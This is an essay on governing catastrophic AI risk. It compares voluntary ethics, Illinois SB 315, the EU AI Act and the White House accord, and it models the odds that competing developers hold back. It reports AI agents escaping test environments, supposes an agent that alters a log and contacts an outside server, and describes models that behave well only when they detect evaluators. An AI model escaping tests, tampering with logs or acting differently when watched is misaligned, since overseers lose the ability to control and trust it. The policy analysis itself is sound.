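Nobody has measured how accurate ethicists' predictions are, and the warnings about AI that came true correctly described the type of failure but not when it would happen. A government would need more evidence than this to decide whether to halt a training run.

However, knowing the type of risk is enough for many useful precautions. A company can isolate its tests properly without knowing when an agent will try to escape. Legislators have already acted on this kind of knowledge. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes SB 315, a state law that requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

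In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction by AI, even though nobody knows how large that risk is. They derive this duty from the human right to life and from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. But they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, so their argument is little help in deciding how much governments must do.

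One way to depend less on foresight is to treat ignorance as a hazard. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes this as normal practice in mature high-risk industries. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the Challenger accident and criticized NASA for taking comfort in earlier flights that had returned safely with damaged seals. The seals were not behaving as their designers expected, and until engineers understood why, a safe return was little evidence that the next flight would be safe. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI agents leave their test environment should stop and find out why, even if no one there has a theory of how AI could end humanity.

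### Finding the people who decide

Large AI projects involve so many people that it can be hard to hold anyone responsible. Mittelstadt adds that often no single person fully understands a system or can predict its behaviour, and that investigators can rarely trace a fault to one member of a team. Agents make responsibility even harder to assign. For example, nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

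But the decisions that matter most for a catastrophe are few and expensive. People approve the budget for the largest training run, choose how to isolate a test, and set the release date. Few companies make these decisions. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the main duties in SB 315 fall only on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

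This reply will be weaker if companies let AI agents make more research decisions. The last identifiable decision may then be a manager's choice to delegate, and she may have little idea what she has delegated.

### Whether ethics reaches the expensive decisions

An ethics code that nobody enforces changes little, and the ethics reviews with the best results covered research projects that cost far less than a large training run. Mittelstadt also points out that a company's fear for its reputation restrains it only while the public remembers the scandal. A sceptic could attribute the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 to this fear, since they came within weeks of embarrassing incidents.

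Incidents do seem to have been the main cause. But a company still has to decide what to stop, for how long and on whose advice, and it will probably decide better if its staff settled these questions beforehand and can speak without fear of dismissal. Ethical instruments are most likely to influence an expensive decision when a manager cannot simply ignore them, for instance because a launch requires a signature or an outside auditor will read the objections, though such requirements also make them more like legal instruments.

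### Good intentions without the technical knowledge

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. About 10 per cent of mothers died in the clinic where doctors and medical students worked, compared with about 4 per cent in the one run by midwives. The doctors carried infection from the autopsy room on their hands. They presumably wished their patients well, but they did not prevent these infections until 1847, when Ignaz Semmelweis had the staff disinfect their hands.

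Many technical researchers think AI developers are in a similar position. If nobody knows how to find out what aims a system has acquired, or how to give it the right ones, a conscientious developer may build a dangerous system just as a careless one would. On this view the problem is technical, and the money would do more good funding research on controlling AI than funding ethicists.

The critics are right that ethics cannot supply the missing knowledge, but people still have to decide whether to proceed without it and what evidence of safety to demand. The Vienna hospital had death records for both clinics. If its managers had been required to investigate any large unexplained difference in death rates, and to send patients to the safer clinic in the meantime, they could have saved many lives before anyone knew the cause.

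Nuclear regulators apply a stricter form of this rule, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the designers of an American reactor must show that its core is expected to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. Regulators also aim to keep the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans face. Wasil and colleagues propose the same approach, which they call affirmative safety, for advanced AI. A regulator would name the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and a company could not develop or deploy a system until it had shown that the risks were below those limits. Their illustrative limit for widespread loss of control is 1 in 100,000.

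The company could offer evidence about a system's behaviour, its internal workings or the way it was trained. Behaviour is the easiest to study, but tests alone cannot establish such a low risk. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than one task in 100,000, a developer would need to run about 300,000 tests in a row without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use. A system that recognised them as tests could pass every one and behave differently afterwards. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that some models could already recognise tests in 2024.

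They therefore suggest testing how well developers can look inside a model. Testers prepare two models that give identical answers. One has learned to follow instructions, and the other has learned to follow them only when it infers that an evaluator is paying attention. The developers must distinguish the models using only their internal workings. In a harder version, there are 100 models, and the developers do not know how many are deceptive. The test is fair because the testers know the right answers. However, deception that testers deliberately put into a model may be easier to find than deception that arises by accident.

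In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on the internal workings of AI systems that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Researchers have learned more since then, but apparently not enough. The incidents of summer 2026 supported Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton school, who had told reporters in May that even the companies building these systems seemed "unable to reliably predict or control" them (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026).

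If developers must prove a system safe and cannot, they have to wait. The lack of technical knowledge is therefore a reason for restraint, and deciding on restraint is a matter for ethics and law. But the comparison with reactors is imperfect, because engineers can estimate the risk to a reactor core by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they know from long records. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI system, so if a regulator demanded a risk below 1 in 100,000, developers would either invent a number or not apply.

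Critics could fairly call that a ban. Supporters might agree and answer that it would end when the research succeeded, which would give companies a strong reason to fund the research. But the ban would bind only the companies the regulator could reach.

### Five developers deciding independently

Suppose five companies can each train a dangerous system, and a single training run is enough to cause a disaster. If each company independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. If better professional ethics raises each company's chance to 90 per cent, the chance that all five hold back rises to 59 per cent. The table also shows what happens if one reckless company stays at 50 per cent whatever the others do.

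| | Careful developers at 80% | Careful developers at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Five careful developers | 33% | 59% |
| Four careful developers and a reckless one | 20% | 33% |

Even in the best of these cases, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one company goes ahead. The decision will probably come up more than once. If the five careful companies faced it three times, and each had a 90 per cent chance of holding back each time, the chance that all of them held back every time would be 21 per cent.

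Raising the reckless company's chance of holding back from 50 to 80 per cent, with the other four left at 80, would increase the chance that all five hold back from 20 to 33 per cent. Raising each of the other four from 80 to 90 per cent would have the same effect. But the careful companies are likely to be the most willing to listen to ethicists.

This arithmetic may overstate the danger of competition, because it assumes that one unrestrained run is enough for a disaster. If each such run has only a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the risk is roughly proportional to the expected number of runs. Among five careful companies, that number falls from 1 to 0.5 when each company's chance of restraint rises from 80 to 90 per cent, so the risk roughly halves. With four careful companies and the reckless one, it falls from 1.3 to 0.9, a reduction of about 31 per cent, so restraint can be worthwhile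 even when it is not unanimous.

But that is true only if rivals do not expand to fill the gap. If a rival takes over the customers and staff of a company that holds back and uses them for an extra training run, the restraint achieves nothing. Restraint has mostly held where people lost little by waiting, and companies in a close race usually stand to lose more.

Companies also watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. This could raise the chance that all of them hold back. If a regulator decided for all five and held them back 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all held back would be 80 per cent instead of 33 per cent, although no single company would be more restrained than before.

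Companies could try to coordinate in the same way by agreement, but competition law may forbid it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A statute could require every company to do what the companies might not be allowed to agree on among themselves.

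One country's statute would not reach foreign companies that do no business there. Druzin and colleagues think competition from Chinese models has intensified the AI race. If they are right that every state has a duty to regulate the risk of extinction, that duty would cover the companies the statute cannot reach. But courts and governments would first have to accept the argument, and no international body has the power to inspect training runs around the world.

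### Ethics as a substitute for law

In 2018 Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology policy, argued that companies were using ethics to escape regulation, a practice critics call ethics washing. Thilo Hagendorff, a German ethicist who compared 22 sets of AI guidelines in 2020, added that ethics has no enforcement mechanism and that guidelines can help persuade legislators that binding laws are unnecessary.

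Mittelstadt observes that when companies commit to principles and codes, policymakers gain a reason not to pursue new regulation. A minister may cite the work of a company's ethicists as grounds for waiting, even if everyone involved is sincere. By the time the principles have visibly failed, the technology may be much harder to control.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks like a good example. President Trump and the heads of six leading technology companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring list its four layers:

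- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors

The accord is voluntary, and its drafters said only that turning these steps into law might make sense "over time". According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice-president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and three years later Congress was still only considering a law.

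It is hard to say whether the promises caused the delay. A president who opposes regulation would probably have resisted it without them, and Congress might have done nothing anyway. In the meantime, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. These frameworks started as voluntary company policies, such as Anthropic's in 2023, so legislators could copy the companies' own ethics work.

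OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Their support counts against the simplest version of the charge, that companies promote ethics to avoid any law at all, but it does not show that they want a strict law. OpenAI told legislators that it hoped for a common national standard, and a company may support a moderate law to prevent a stricter one.

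A weak law can also displace a stronger one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since been reworking it to spare stronger state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she also wants audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes.

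The accord has not yet ended demands for legislation. Proposals circulating before the new Congress range from mandatory shutdown switches to a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), though divided government makes their prospects uncertain.

Wagner wanted companies to keep making ethical commitments, but with independent oversight and a clear account of how those commitments relate to the law. A promise to run a shutdown drill every month and publish the results would meet much of that standard. It is also specific enough for a legislator to copy into a bill later, unlike a promise to "develop AI responsibly."

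### Promises, audits and powers to stop a model

In early December 2026 the accord had no results to judge. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, but would only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The Illinois law and the European Union's AI Act are stronger in different ways.

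| | What a company must do | Who checks | If it fails | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Adopt the four layers of control | An auditor it hires, and its own board | No legal penalty | Deadlines in December and January |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours | An independent auditor it hires; the state attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Signed in July; frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
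| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible limits on sales | Enforceable since August |
| American nuclear rules | Show that a reactor is safe enough before running it | A federal regulator | No licence | Long established |

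Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* (formerly SB 315) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The law firm Akerman points out that the law's audit determines whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A company could therefore pass by committing to little and doing it. Auditors would still catch a company that claimed to test for dangerous abilities and did not, which neither California nor New York has a clear way to do. But unlike the designer of a reactor, a developer does not have to convince anyone that its system is safe.

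The penalties are also small for the largest companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times as much. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it. Of the three AI regimes, only the European one lets officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

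European officials have used these powers cautiously. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. That autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Officially it had only requested information, but Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The companies may invoke the AI Act's exemptions for research, though the same sources think the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk.

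ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Even a regulator that can impose billion-dollar fines depends on people inside a company to notice an incident, recognise that it is serious and report it. If they are careless or afraid, the regulator will hear late or not at all. Law can protect those people and punish their employer for silence, but they still have to notice the incident.

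### Judgement under an incomplete law

Suppose SB 315's reporting duty applies and an engineer finds that an agent altered a log and contacted an outside server during a test, though nobody was hurt. According to Hunton, deception by a model counts as a critical safety incident if it happens outside a controlled test, helps the model evade its developer's oversight and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyer could argue that the incident does not count because the test was still running, while the engineer could answer that the test stopped being controlled when the agent contacted the outside server.

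The wording supports both readings, but the law's purpose favours the engineer's, because officials would want to know about an agent that breaks out of a test. A professional who puts the public first would recommend filing a report and explaining the doubt in it, while an employee who asks only what the company can get away with would say nothing.

The deadline leaves a similar gap. Levi and colleagues explain that the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A manager could therefore postpone the deadline by postponing the investigation. It would be hard to write a precise law against failing to investigate, but engineers' existing duty of due care covers it.

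Auditors will need judgement as well, because they must decide whether a company has "substantially complied". TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Subjectivity alone is not a good objection, because accountants and doctors make such judgements every day. But accountants and doctors have training, precedents and licences to lose, and AI auditors have few of these so far.

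AI auditors depend on the companies they inspect. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from a demanding answer, but it is a good question. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Andersen's accountants had licences and a code of ethics, but they approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and limited the consulting they could sell to the companies they audit. California has taken a first step in this direction for AI with laws signed in the autumn of 2026 that set up a process for validating auditors.

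Even an honest and competent auditor will find problems that the Illinois law does not require the audit to cover. For example, a company might follow its framework fully but set the threshold for a dangerous ability so high that no model ever reaches it. The audit report must include recommendations where a company has failed to comply, but an auditor who warned that the framework itself was weak would be doing so voluntarily, and the warning would go to the company that chooses next year's auditor.
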